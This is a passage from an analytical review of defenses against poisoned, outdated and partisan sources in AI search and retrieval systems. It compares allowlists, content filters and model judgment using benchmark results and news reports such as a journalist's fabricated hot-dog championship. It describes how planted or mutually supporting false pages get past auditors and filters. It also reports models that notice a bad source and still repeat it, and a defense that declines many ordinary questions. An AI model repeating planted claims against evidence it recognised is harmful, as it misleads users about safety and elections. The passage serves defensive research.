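Agreement among sources can still distort the scores in Lu and colleagues' system through user feedback, even though the system doesn't measure agreement directly. If three blogs deny the recall and the model confidently repeats the denial, the heater's owner has little reason to doubt it. She may report that the answer was right, and the system will then raise the scores of the blogs that influenced the answer. Researchers can check answers against a key in experiments, but a user who asks whether there is a recall usually doesn't know.

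An operator can reduce the risk by including questions whose answers someone has already checked. For the heater system, these could cover 50 past recalls from the regulator's database and 50 heaters that inspectors have found to be safe. The seller's blogs would then get a lower reliability score whenever they denied a recall in the set, even if they all agreed with one another. The operator could also treat sites with the same owner or the same text as one source before counting their votes.

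Checking a source against known answers measures only its past behavior. Hwang and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over a reliable account and publish falsehoods before the system updates the account's score. The operator can estimate reliability more often, but until the next update the system would give the false posts the same weight as the real owner's posts.

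## Whether recognizing a bad source stops it from shaping the answer

A model's judgment can protect the owner of the recalled heater only if the model detects something wrong with the blogs, such as the incorrect model number, weighs the three blogs correctly against the regulator's notice, and writes an answer that reflects that weighing. If any of these steps fails, the model can tell her that the heater is safe, but the remedy depends on which step failed. A model that doesn't detect the problem may need more information or another search. Neither will help a model that detects the problem and repeats the blogs' claim anyway, and supporters of filtering would say that such a model should never have received the blogs.

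### Stopping at the first plausible page

A model that reads one false page and stops has little chance of noticing that the page is false. To test this, Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, had GPT-5 write four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, companies and events that don't exist. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions about these worlds, ten times each, and let them search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. They then repeated the test with one false article at the top of the first search results. All the accurate articles remained available. Accuracy, in percent, was:

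| Model | Without the false article | With the false article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

Two smaller models got almost every question wrong in both conditions.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles put it at $2.5 million. The false article put it at $8.7 million, cited a made-up review and dismissed the $2.5 million figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 gave the same wrong answer after reading five or six articles, including accurate ones. That looks more like a failure to weigh conflicting evidence.

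The false article barely changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 search and reading tool calls per question without the article and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high as their accuracy collapsed, so a developer couldn't catch these errors by holding back low-confidence answers. The prompt had already told the models to be skeptical and to compare sources.

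People using the same search tool got 98% of questions right without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this only as a check that the questions were answerable. It is a weak comparison with the models because it covered only 50 questions from one world, and people answered each question under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer. Shah and Ozgur also tested the false article only in the top position, and it might do much less harm in fifth place.

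*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a milder test, adding one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the end of a list of real Google results. It tested 17 models on 300 cases, divided equally among misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of cases when it simply received the search results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% in a "deep research" system that plans several searches and reviews what it has found.

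Much of that improvement came from searching more. Dong and colleagues varied how many searches GPT-4.1-mini could run, and in some tests made it use all of them. The share of unsafe answers was:

| Who decides when to stop | Up to 3 searches | Up to 6 | Up to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| The developer, who requires every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |

Allowing the model more searches didn't lower the rate when it could stop early. When the developer required nine searches, the rate fell by half. Defenders of model judgment can say that a good judge searches again when the evidence is thin. These figures suggest that extra searches do help, but that this model wouldn't run them unless required to. Part of the gain may also come from dilution, because the bad page appeared only in the first search and each later search added genuine pages.

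These percentages don't estimate how often real searches go wrong, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and each case included a bad page by design. In a separate sample of 8,933 highly ranked search results, they found that 4.3% came from content farms or similarly poor sites.

### Pages that were once correct

An outdated page can be hard to recognize because it was accurate when it was written. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without any documents, then gave the model one outdated document and asked again.

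When the prompt gave the document's year but no advice about using it, the document led Llama-3.1-8B to abandon 30% of its correct answers on the medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B to abandon 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

The higher figures are hard to attribute to poor judgment, because the models were following instructions in the prompt. Developers have a good reason to write such instructions, which let current documents correct an out-of-date model. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied current documents with the same instruction, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, including nearly all those they had got wrong on their own. But the same instruction can also lead an up-to-date model to give wrong answers when the documents are old.

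A newer model, GPT-5.5, was no safer in medicine. It answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without documents, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, apparently when it was told to follow the document. It did better in the other subjects, losing 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are tiny.

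Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could tell when a document had expired. They took 50 reversals and asked each question as of two dates, one when the old advice still applied and one after its withdrawal. The document itself stayed the same. Their measure is

gap = (share of old answers while the advice applied) − (share of old answers after it ended)

A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

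| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates only | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| A sentence stating when the advice stopped applying | 0.18 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same information in a small table | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first row are partly due to missing information. Plenty of ten-year-old medical advice is still correct, so a date alone doesn't show that a document has expired. The two large models failed mostly for this reason, and they used the information almost perfectly when the prompt stated when the advice had ended. The smaller models often failed even then.

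Somebody has to record that information, and a pipeline that has a document's expiry date could delete the document after that date. Keeping it helps answer questions about the past, such as whether the heater was already under recall when its owner bought it in March. A developer who has only publication dates can rank newer documents higher. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, doing so reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were correct. When the dates were wrong, the ranking never put the current document first, which was worse than ignoring dates.

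### Treating repetition as support

A model can have sensible views about sources and still weigh them badly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Each model saw two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as someone's date of birth, and had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers measured how the choice changed when they named a source for each table:

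SP = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when a government agency supplies A and a social media user supplies B, then SP is 12 points in favor of the agency. Because the people and sources were fictional, the models couldn't rely on facts or reputations from their training. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, since models often favor whichever option comes first or last.

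In the overall ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users, an order most people would recognize. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The researchers then set one government table against a claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The middle column shows how far each presentation moved the models' preference, on average, from what it was when each claim appeared once.

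| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift, in points | Which claim the models favored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two users, named above one shared table | 6.2 | Government |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded strongly to a second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence, and only slightly to a second user, whose agreement is at least weak evidence. In the heater example, they might give blog C full weight even though it copied blog A.

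Schuster and colleagues tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original preferences. Training worked better. They took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained a copy of it to minimize

L = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

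where D measures how far apart two models' answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary preferences close to the original's. The second penalizes the copy for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency disagreed with a social media user. It worked on these sources even though the training examples had included only newspapers and named individuals.

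This weighting error therefore looks at least partly fixable, but the test was artificial. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and both claims were equally plausible. A developer could also delete exact copies before the model reads them. That wouldn't catch one blogger's rewrite of another's post, and software that merged everything with the same meaning would also merge reports from people who had checked independently.

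### Detecting a problem and repeating the claim anyway

Recognizing a weak source does not always stop a model from using it, so a developer cannot simply ask a model which sources it trusts and rely on the reply. Schuster and colleagues compared models' direct ratings of sources with the choices the models made when facts conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the ratings showed the same preference as the choices, but more strongly. In 38, they showed the opposite preference.

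Ahmed and colleagues found a starker mismatch. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to label documents as current, superseded or uncertain, and it labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. In a separate prompt, it gave the outdated recommendation on 32 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly unaided. But it had also labeled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels weren't good evidence that it could recognize outdated ones. The second prompt also told it to follow the document, so it might have given the outdated recommendation even if it had recognized the document as outdated.

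Dong and colleagues describe a "knowledge-action gap" in GPT-4.1-mini. When they used the model as a separate detector only to find unreliable pages, it caught 44.2% of them. Removing the pages it caught roughly halved unsafe answers in the two search systems they tested. Adding a reminder to the prompt that some pages might be unreliable had little effect.

GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers in 90.5% of cases when it simply received the search results. When asked to detect the bad page, it succeeded in 44.2%. If both figures cover the same cases, the two groups must overlap in at least 90.5 + 44.2 − 100 = 34.7% of them. That would mean that in at least a third of cases, the model could identify the bad page when asked to, but still gave the unsafe answer when it had a question to answer. In 55.8% of cases, it missed the page even when looking for it, so the detector can't help there.

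The most direct test of the gap comes from Yu and colleagues, who told DeepSeek-Chat to check documents for contradictions as it reasoned, to ignore suspicious information and to lean toward "I don't know" when documents conflicted. They also tried a two-stage check, in which the model first classified the whole set of documents as safe or dangerous, and relied on its training if they were dangerous. The share of answers that endorsed the planted claim was:

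| Defense | Scientific claims (SciFact) | Google queries (Natural Questions) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% |
| Check for contradictions while answering | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Classify the documents, then answer | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Cordon-MAS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues report that the model endorsed planted claims in 24% of cases despite detecting contradictions in its reasoning, and that it said "I don't know" on 82% of the poisoned questions. Those percentages add up to 106%, so if they cover the same questions, some answers must have done both. An answer like "the documents suggest that there is no recall, but I don't know" would mislead the heater's owner less than a flat denial, but a single endorsement rate doesn't distinguish between them. With only 50 questions per dataset, the drop from 34% to 24% amounts to ten answers and could be chance,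 though chance is much less likely to explain the difference between 24% and zero.

Recognizing that a source is outdated can control the answer in some conditions. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the same advice with two dates, one when the advice was valid and one after it had expired. They then copied the model's internal calculations for the first date into the run with the second. This moved the model's preference toward the old answer by 23 logits, the scores a model gives its options before converting them into probabilities. Copying the calculations around the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, moved it by 0.04. The researchers tested only 20 cases, all ones in which the model already switched answers correctly, so the experiment shows that the date can control the answer but doesn't establish that it usually does.

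### Keeping the original text from the component that answers

Yu and colleagues conclude that prompting can't solve the problem while the model that writes the answer still reads the planted text. In Cordon-MAS, their own system, the component that writes the answer receives only claims that the auditor and the gate have approved. The extractor turns a sentence about research on the herb coltsfoot, for example, into "coltsfoot, supports, sleep", without the persuasive wording. The auditor then gives each claim a risk score:

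R = I × (1 − S)

S is the share of other documents' claims about the same subject that agree with this one. I measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves the claim out. The auditor rejects any claim with R above 0.65, because a planted claim from a single page tends to have a lot of influence and little support.

The formula works well against one false page among several accurate ones, but it handles the heater case badly. Two of the three other pages agree with each blog's denial, so S is 0.67, R can't exceed 0.33, and the auditor approves all three denials. No other page supports the regulator's notice, so its S is 0 and its R equals I. If removing the notice would change the answer enough to make I 0.8, the auditor rejects it. The gate would then receive three consistent denials, and the system would confidently tell the user there was no recall.

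In the main test, which covered five datasets, Cordon-MAS endorsed planted claims in 2.1% of cases. A system with no defense did so in 27.5%, and the next best defense, which answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results, did so in 14.3%. With three other models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B, Cordon-MAS had rates between 0% and 6% on the two datasets used in the prompting test.

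Yu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The average rate rose from 6% to 29% without the gate and to 41% without the auditor. The 41% is higher than the 27.5% for the undefended system in the main test, though the two tests may not be exactly comparable. The component that wrote the answers still never read an original page, so separating it from the text gave little protection by itself. Most of the protection came from checking the claims. Yu and colleagues present the separation as the main idea, but their results support filtering claims instead of whole documents.

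The system often refuses to answer even when nobody has planted anything. From the averages Yu and colleagues give, 100 ordinary questions would turn out roughly like this:

| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 53 | 47 | 0 |
| Cordon-MAS | 49 | 11 | 40 |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Cordon-MAS then scores higher than the undefended system when 49 − 11c is greater than 53 − 47c, which is true whenever c is above about 0.11. For a question about a fire hazard, c would be far higher. But the undefended system had to answer every question, and allowing it to refuse might have removed many of its 47 errors. Yu and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

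Refusals were most common on questions that need facts from several documents. Cordon-MAS answered only 40% of those, because its extractor reads each document separately and can miss a conclusion that depends on two of them. It also took 2.2 times as long as the undefended system and cost 2.8 times as much. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which presents a rival defense, accepts that Cordon-MAS blocks attacks that depend on the answering model reading persuasive text. Its own defense lets the text through and has models from several companies vote on the answer. Neither system has been tested against the attacks designed to test the other, so their reported success rates can't show which is better.

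Results for Cordon-MAS also varied a lot between samples. On SciFact, planted claims succeeded 2.0% of the time in one sample and 26.5% in another. The rates for undefended DeepSeek-Chat on SciFact were 62%, 54% and 43% in different parts of the paper. Most samples had 50 questions, so a reported zero means only that planted claims rarely succeeded in that test.

False documents that support one another remain the main weakness, as the heater example would suggest. When Yu and colleagues planted documents designed to agree with one another, 70.3% got past the auditor and 63.3% got through the whole system. False documents presented as corrections to earlier research succeeded in 26% of SciFact cases, even after the researchers had the auditor judge whether claims were plausible using what the model learned in training. They conclude that the auditor needs evidence from outside the search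 results, such as publishers' credentials or a trusted database.

### Whether reading a page means being swayed by it

Yu and colleagues argue that a model can't inspect a passage without being influenced by it. The argument rests on the model's attention weights. In simplified form, an attention head computes

h = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where each v holds information about one earlier piece of text and each α is the weight on it. The weights are all positive, so any planted passage contributes something. An instruction to ignore the passage may shrink its weights but can't guarantee that they reach zero. Yu and colleagues call this an informal observation, and as a description of the calculation it is sound.

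A bad source can influence the model's calculation without changing its answer. Suppose the regulator's notice gives "recall" a log-odds of 3, which is a probability of 95%, and the blogs then subtract 0.5. The probability falls to 92%, so a model that gives the likelier answer still reports the recall. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B read the outdated advice every time, but it gave the current answer to all 50 questions when the prompt stated that the advice no longer applied.

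Some influence is also desirable. If the blogs' denials are circulating widely, the owner may have already read them, and a good answer would correct them. A component that never receives the denials can't do that.

The argument also applies to the extractor in Cordon-MAS, which has to read the planted page to summarize it. Its summary goes to the auditor and, if approved, to the component that writes the answer. Cordon-MAS therefore limits how a false page can influence the answer but does not prevent it, since a claim such as "no recall on this heater" can do harm without persuasive wording.

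A passage's influence is hard to test directly. *RAGuard* (2026), which shares only its name with Cheng and colleagues' filter, removes one passage at a time and measures how the answer changes. This can expose a single false document. But if three blogs all deny the recall, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the three together determine the answer. A developer could then wrongly conclude that all three blogs are harmless.

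Supporters of separation can reply that they want a guarantee rather than an average success rate. *From Models to Services* (2026), an overview of security for AI models offered as online services, describes several designs whose protection doesn't depend on the model resisting bad text. In one of these, called CaMeL, a trusted model plans the whole task from the user's request alone, while another model reads the untrusted pages but can't choose actions. Such a system can't handle a task in which the next step depends on what a page contains. The guarantee also mostly covers hidden instructions. CaMeL could stop a blog from making the system send an email, but if the user asks whether there is a recall, the blog can still supply the wrong answer.

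Models trained to reason at length before answering may be able to read untrusted text safely. Yu and colleagues' prompting test doesn't rule this out, because it used DeepSeek-Chat, a general chat model. Dong and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to resist unreliable pages better than other models. The safest combination they describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, gave unsafe answers in 4.6% of cases. That is close to the rates for Cordon-MAS, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

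But o1, o3 and GPT-5 are reasoning models too, and in Shah and Ozgur's test one false article cut their accuracy by roughly two-thirds or more. Differences between the two experiments may explain much of this. Dong and colleagues put the false page last and supplied the text of the genuine pages with it. Shah and Ozgur put it first, and a model saw other pages only if it chose to open them. Their test was also set in an invented world, so the model's training couldn't help. If these differences are the explanation, reasoning models are fairly good at comparing pages they have been given but poor at looking for the ones they lack.

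Greater capability doesn't always help, either. Without a defense, GPT-4o endorsed planted claims more often than DeepSeek-Chat did (52% to 43% on SciFact and 38% to 4% on Natural Questions). Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being better at following instructions. That explanation would also fit GPT-5.5's heavy losses on outdated medical documents.

A fairer test would give one reasoning model the original pages in some runs and only the extracted claims in others, with the same checks and the same option to refuse. None of these researchers ran this test. If the model did as well with the original pages as with the claims, the developer could avoid most of the extra cost. The model would also keep details that short claims leave out, such as the two sentences in blog C that match blog A word for word.

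## Which approach carries over to new topics and new sources

A developer can test a defense only on pages and questions that exist at the time, but people will later use it on pages that nobody has written yet. A method generalizes if it still works on material that its designers didn't use to build or tune it. For unreliable sources, new material could mean a publisher nobody has rated, a subject or language nobody tested, or a kind of falsehood nobody anticipated. Going by how each defense works, we would expect roughly this:

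| New material | Allowlist | Filter that checks content | Model's own judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrated publisher | Excludes it, good or bad | Treats it like any other | Must go by the page, with no reputation to rely on |
| Untested subject or language | Works if the list has enough good sources on it | May need new thresholds | Works if the model knows enough about it |
| New kind of falsehood | Stops it unless it appears on a listed site | Stops it if it shows the signs the filter looks for | Stops it if the model can work out what is wrong |

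Much of the recent evidence comes from journalists and companies that asked commercial chatbots questions. They can see the answers and citations but not the search ranking or filters behind them. When one chatbot does better than another, they usually can't tell whether its filters or its model made the difference.

### When one page supplies the whole answer

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic, and that he had heard changing what AI tools tell people could be as easy as writing a blog post. He named himself the champion and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's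 *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, though Claude didn't.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line. Germain had found a data void, where his page had almost no competition.

Most of the defenses described so far compare sources, and in a data void they have nothing to compare. RA-RAG would be taking a vote with only one source. RAGDefender looks for near-copies, and a lone article has none. TrustRAG checks pages against what the model learned in training, which can't include a contest someone invented last week. The auditor in Cordon-MAS would probably reject the article, because it gives a high risk score to any claim that determines the answer and has no support elsewhere.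 But it would reject the only accurate report of a small-town event for the same reason.

A model can still treat the lack of other pages as evidence if it can estimate how many to expect. Suppose that a lone page like Germain's is right 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and that other sites cover 80% of real championships but never an invented one. Finding no other coverage then multiplies the odds by 0.2, which leaves a 23% chance that the championship took place. For a city council candidate's views on parking, other sites might cover only 20% of genuine positions. Finding no other coverage then multiplies the odds by 0.8, and the page still has a 55% chance of being right. The lack of other pages can therefore help identify an invented championship, but it is much less useful for an obscure local race.

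A credibility score based on the author might have made things worse, since Germain is a technology journalist at a respected broadcaster. An allowlist would have worked, because hardly anyone would have put his personal website on one. The system could then have reported that it found nothing, and the user would have lost nothing because there was no true answer.

Journalists soon filled the void by covering the hoax, and any system that searched the open web could then find the correction without a developer changing anything. A single anonymous comment, posted on February 25 under Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), quotes xAI's chatbot Grok describing the hoax article as deliberately fake, but it doesn't show whether Grok had ever treated the article as true. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has noticed the same pattern in its own tests. Its *Frequently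 Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots start citing fact-checks as they appear.

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the opening of its spam policies to cover AI answers. According to Search Engine Land, the old wording defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The new wording adds attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) reports that the change applied existing rules rather than adding new ones. Google enforces the policies with automated systems and human reviewers, and sites that break them may rank lower or disappear from the results. For a new site, this works much like a blocklist because Google has to detect the abuse before it can act, and Germain's article took only a day to influence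 AI answers.

Google also says it generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. This works well for a new recall notice on a regulator's site, but it depends on the domain keeping the same owner. One of Google's policies prohibits buying an expired domain to exploit its ranking, and the examples include affiliate marketing on a site that a government agency used to run. If the regulator moved to a new domain and let the old one expire, an allowlist would still admit whatever a buyer published on the old domain and exclude the regulator's new site until someone updated the list.

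### Campaign sites that look like local news

Local elections also have data voids, and people have strong reasons to fill them. On September 25, 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* that tested seven chatbots with election questions involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

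If each chatbot gave 24 answers, ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 of them, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, only the larger differences mean much. The overall figure of 48.2% is also a poor guide to election questions in general, because the questions involved sites NewsGuard had already picked out. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells source ratings to the public and advertises testing services and a database of false claims to AI companies.

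The US broadcaster NPR found something similar the following month, in a test that didn't rely on NewsGuard's ratings. The security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 connected websites that mostly promoted Democratic candidates. Ten posed as local news outlets, each promoting one candidate for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, had published only 16 stories, all about the same man. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), NPR reporters asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about the ten races, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited a fake local news outlet. When the reporters asked it about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited a site from the network every time.

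Gemini cited none of the sites, although it had cited partisan sites in 41.7% of its answers in NewsGuard's audit. The two tests used different sites and questions, so the difference could have several causes. But NPR also found none of the sites on the first page of Google's ordinary search results, which suggests that Google's index or ranking had kept them from reaching Gemini's model. If so, the model's own judgment explains little of the result.

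A filter that checks facts would have difficulty catching these sites. Their articles link to voting records and mainstream news reports, so each claim might pass. A site misleads readers by looking like a newspaper when it was set up to promote one candidate. A model could detect this if it examined the whole site and found that all 16 stories praise the same person, but a search usually returns a single article.

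A blocklist would also have been slow to catch these sites. The Alaska Independent, one of the outlets in Novaknown's account, registered its website on May 30, and the Juneau Independent reported on the organization behind it 69 days later, on August 7. NPR examined a network whose operator set up its sites on September 15, and published its findings on October 30, four days before the election. An allowlist would have excluded all of these sites from the start.

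Whoever writes the allowlist still has to get the names right. The Juneau Independent has no connection with the Alaska Independent, but a hurried editor could confuse them. Models have made this kind of mistake too. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots sometimes mistook Russian propaganda sites for the established publications they imitated. Software that checks for an exact web address can't be misled by a similar name, as long as the list has the correct address.

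### Shops at almost the right address

Online shopping tests the same ability on thousands of little-known sites. In September 2026, Podqi, a firm that protects brands' intellectual property, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands. According to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026), the questions included where to buy a brand, whether it shipped internationally and what its regional websites were. Podqi collected 6,795 answers, or 15 per brand from each chatbot if divided evenly. It classed 718 of the 4,437 domains it examined as risky, according to Origo's *Veszélyes webáruházakat ajánlhat a ChatGPT, a Gemini és a Perplexity* (2026).

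At least one risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reports that in Podqi's research, more than 18% of answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". That is higher than all three chatbots' rates, so it can't be their average and probably counts something broader. Podqi sells protection against such sites, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

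The chatbots did worse where reliable information was likely to be scarce. Origo reports that risky sites appeared about twice as often for small brands as for large ones. The rate reached 16% for questions about international delivery and regional shops, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. Some brands had no official shop in the relevant country, so the right answer was that none existed.

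A data void can also open when a business closes. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and lost its own website after the retailer Next took it over. TechSpot's *PSA* reports that scammers then put up copies of the website and ChatGPT linked to them. OpenAI has since removed the copies from its search index, which protects shoppers from those sites but not from new ones at other addresses.

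An allowlist would help a lot with famous brands. CBS News reports that Perplexity called us-stussy.com the official site of the clothing brand Stussy, whose real address is stussy.com. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters, an entry for stussy.com would exclude us-stussy.com, because the hyphen makes it a separate domain that anyone could have registered. The entry would still admit us.stussy.com, because the dot makes it a subdomain of stussy.com.

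But an allowlist of official shops would also exclude many sites that Podqi didn't class as risky. There were 3,719 such domains, and if each brand has one official site, the allowlist would drop more than 3,500 of them, many presumably ordinary retailers. A simpler check would remove some of the risky sites without this loss. According to Daily Pakistan, 367 of the 718 risky domains were inactive, so software could catch many of them by trying to open each page before recommending it.

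### What a restricted list leaves unanswered

To measure how many correct answers a model loses because of an allowlist, a researcher would have to ask it the same questions with and without the list. None of the tests described here did this for local news, small languages or recent events. Critics of allowlists can describe plausible losses in all three areas, but they have no reliable figure for any of them.

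In NPR's test, Gemini avoided the partisan network entirely but declined to answer seven of the 37 questions (19%) and referred the reporters to other sources. This gives a rough idea of how many questions a cautious system can leave unanswered. If Google had a special rule for election questions, though, the refusals might have had nothing to do with which sources were available.

Whether refusing is better depends on how reliable the excluded pages are. Suppose that approved sources can answer 600 of 1,000 questions about local candidates, that only campaign sites can answer another 300, and that nobody has written about the remaining 100. An allowlist leaves 400 questions unanswered, while a system that searches the open web leaves 100. If the campaign sites give a fair answer half the time, the open system provides 150 more good answers and 150 misleading ones. That is worthwhile only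 if a misleading answer hurts less than a good answer helps, which seems unlikely for someone about to vote.

An operator might also approve a newspaper that the system can't read. Many news organizations block AI companies' crawlers because the crawlers take articles without bringing in revenue, whereas every site in the partisan network explicitly admitted them, NPR found. In 2024, VOA reported that NewsGuard had found two-thirds of high-quality news sites blocking AI models. That share may have changed as publishers signed licensing deals. To know how much a list covers, an operator would have to count the pages the system can retrieve.

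Small languages could cause trouble for every approach. Someone who writes an allowlist in English may not know which Hungarian consumer groups are reliable, and a model's training data may include little about them. A filter that looks for odd wording could flag ordinary text in these languages. Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard, for example, uses GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English text, to measure how improbable a passage is. In a collection with only a few Hungarian pages, it might score an ordinary Hungarian recall notice as garbled. A developer could recalibrate the filter for each language, but would need a language model trained on that language and enough reliable pages to set the thresholds.

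### Falsehoods unlike the ones in the tests

Researchers have tested fairly directly whether content filters generalize, by keeping a filter the same and changing the documents or the attack. The results are mostly discouraging. TrustRAG raised far more false alarms on financial documents than on medical ones, and RAGuard missed most planted passages when no single feature marked them as planted.

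Training a model to weigh sources has carried over better in the few tests available. The model that Schuster and colleagues trained to ignore repetition also improved on kinds of sources it hadn't seen in training, though the test facts were much like those in its training examples.

Falsehoods on the real web can be harder to recognize than ones a language model has written for an experiment. RAGuard, a 2025 benchmark unrelated to the filter of the same name, therefore takes its misleading evidence from Reddit discussions of political claims. These posts can mislead by leaving out context without stating anything false. The AI systems tested did worse with the retrieved posts than with no documents. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that success against invented articles may not carry over to ordinary arguments between people.

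Chatbots did better in a more recent test. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, though the AI summaries above some search results called for more caution. Fact-checkers may already have published corrections to many of the stories by the time of the test, so the result shows that chatbots can handle recent propaganda, but not how they would do in the first hours, before anyone has checked it.

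Models also differ a great deal in how they handle a trick that no fact-checker has covered. In Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, the author sent nine models to choose a present from ten listings. One was an obvious fake from a made-up shop, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of its rivals'. The share of trips on which each model bought the fake was:

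| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| Google | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 48% | 39% |

Each company's top model did best, which supports the idea that judgment improves as models do. But Anthropic's middle model, Claude Sonnet, bought the fake on more than half of its trips, while Claude Opus never did. A developer who tests one model and then switches to a cheaper one from the same company can't assume that its judgment will be similar. Of the 315 times the models wrote that a deal looked suspicious, they still bought the fake 137 times.

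A one-line filter could have matched Claude Opus here by dropping every listing priced at less than a third of its cheapest rival. That would have removed all the fakes before they reached any model. The same rule would miss a fake at half the usual price and hide a genuine clearance sale.

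## What an outsider can inspect and correct

Suppose the heater's owner complains to the safety regulator that an AI system told her there was no recall. An investigator would want to see what the system did with the recall notice, reproduce the result, find its cause, and get it corrected without making other answers worse. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, an operator who logs every ranking may be able to show that the notice ranked fourth but not explain why.

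| Method | See the decision | Reproduce it | Trace it to a cause | Correct it without side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowlist | Yes, if the operator shares the list | Yes | Yes, to an entry and whoever made it | Mostly, though one entry can cover a whole site |
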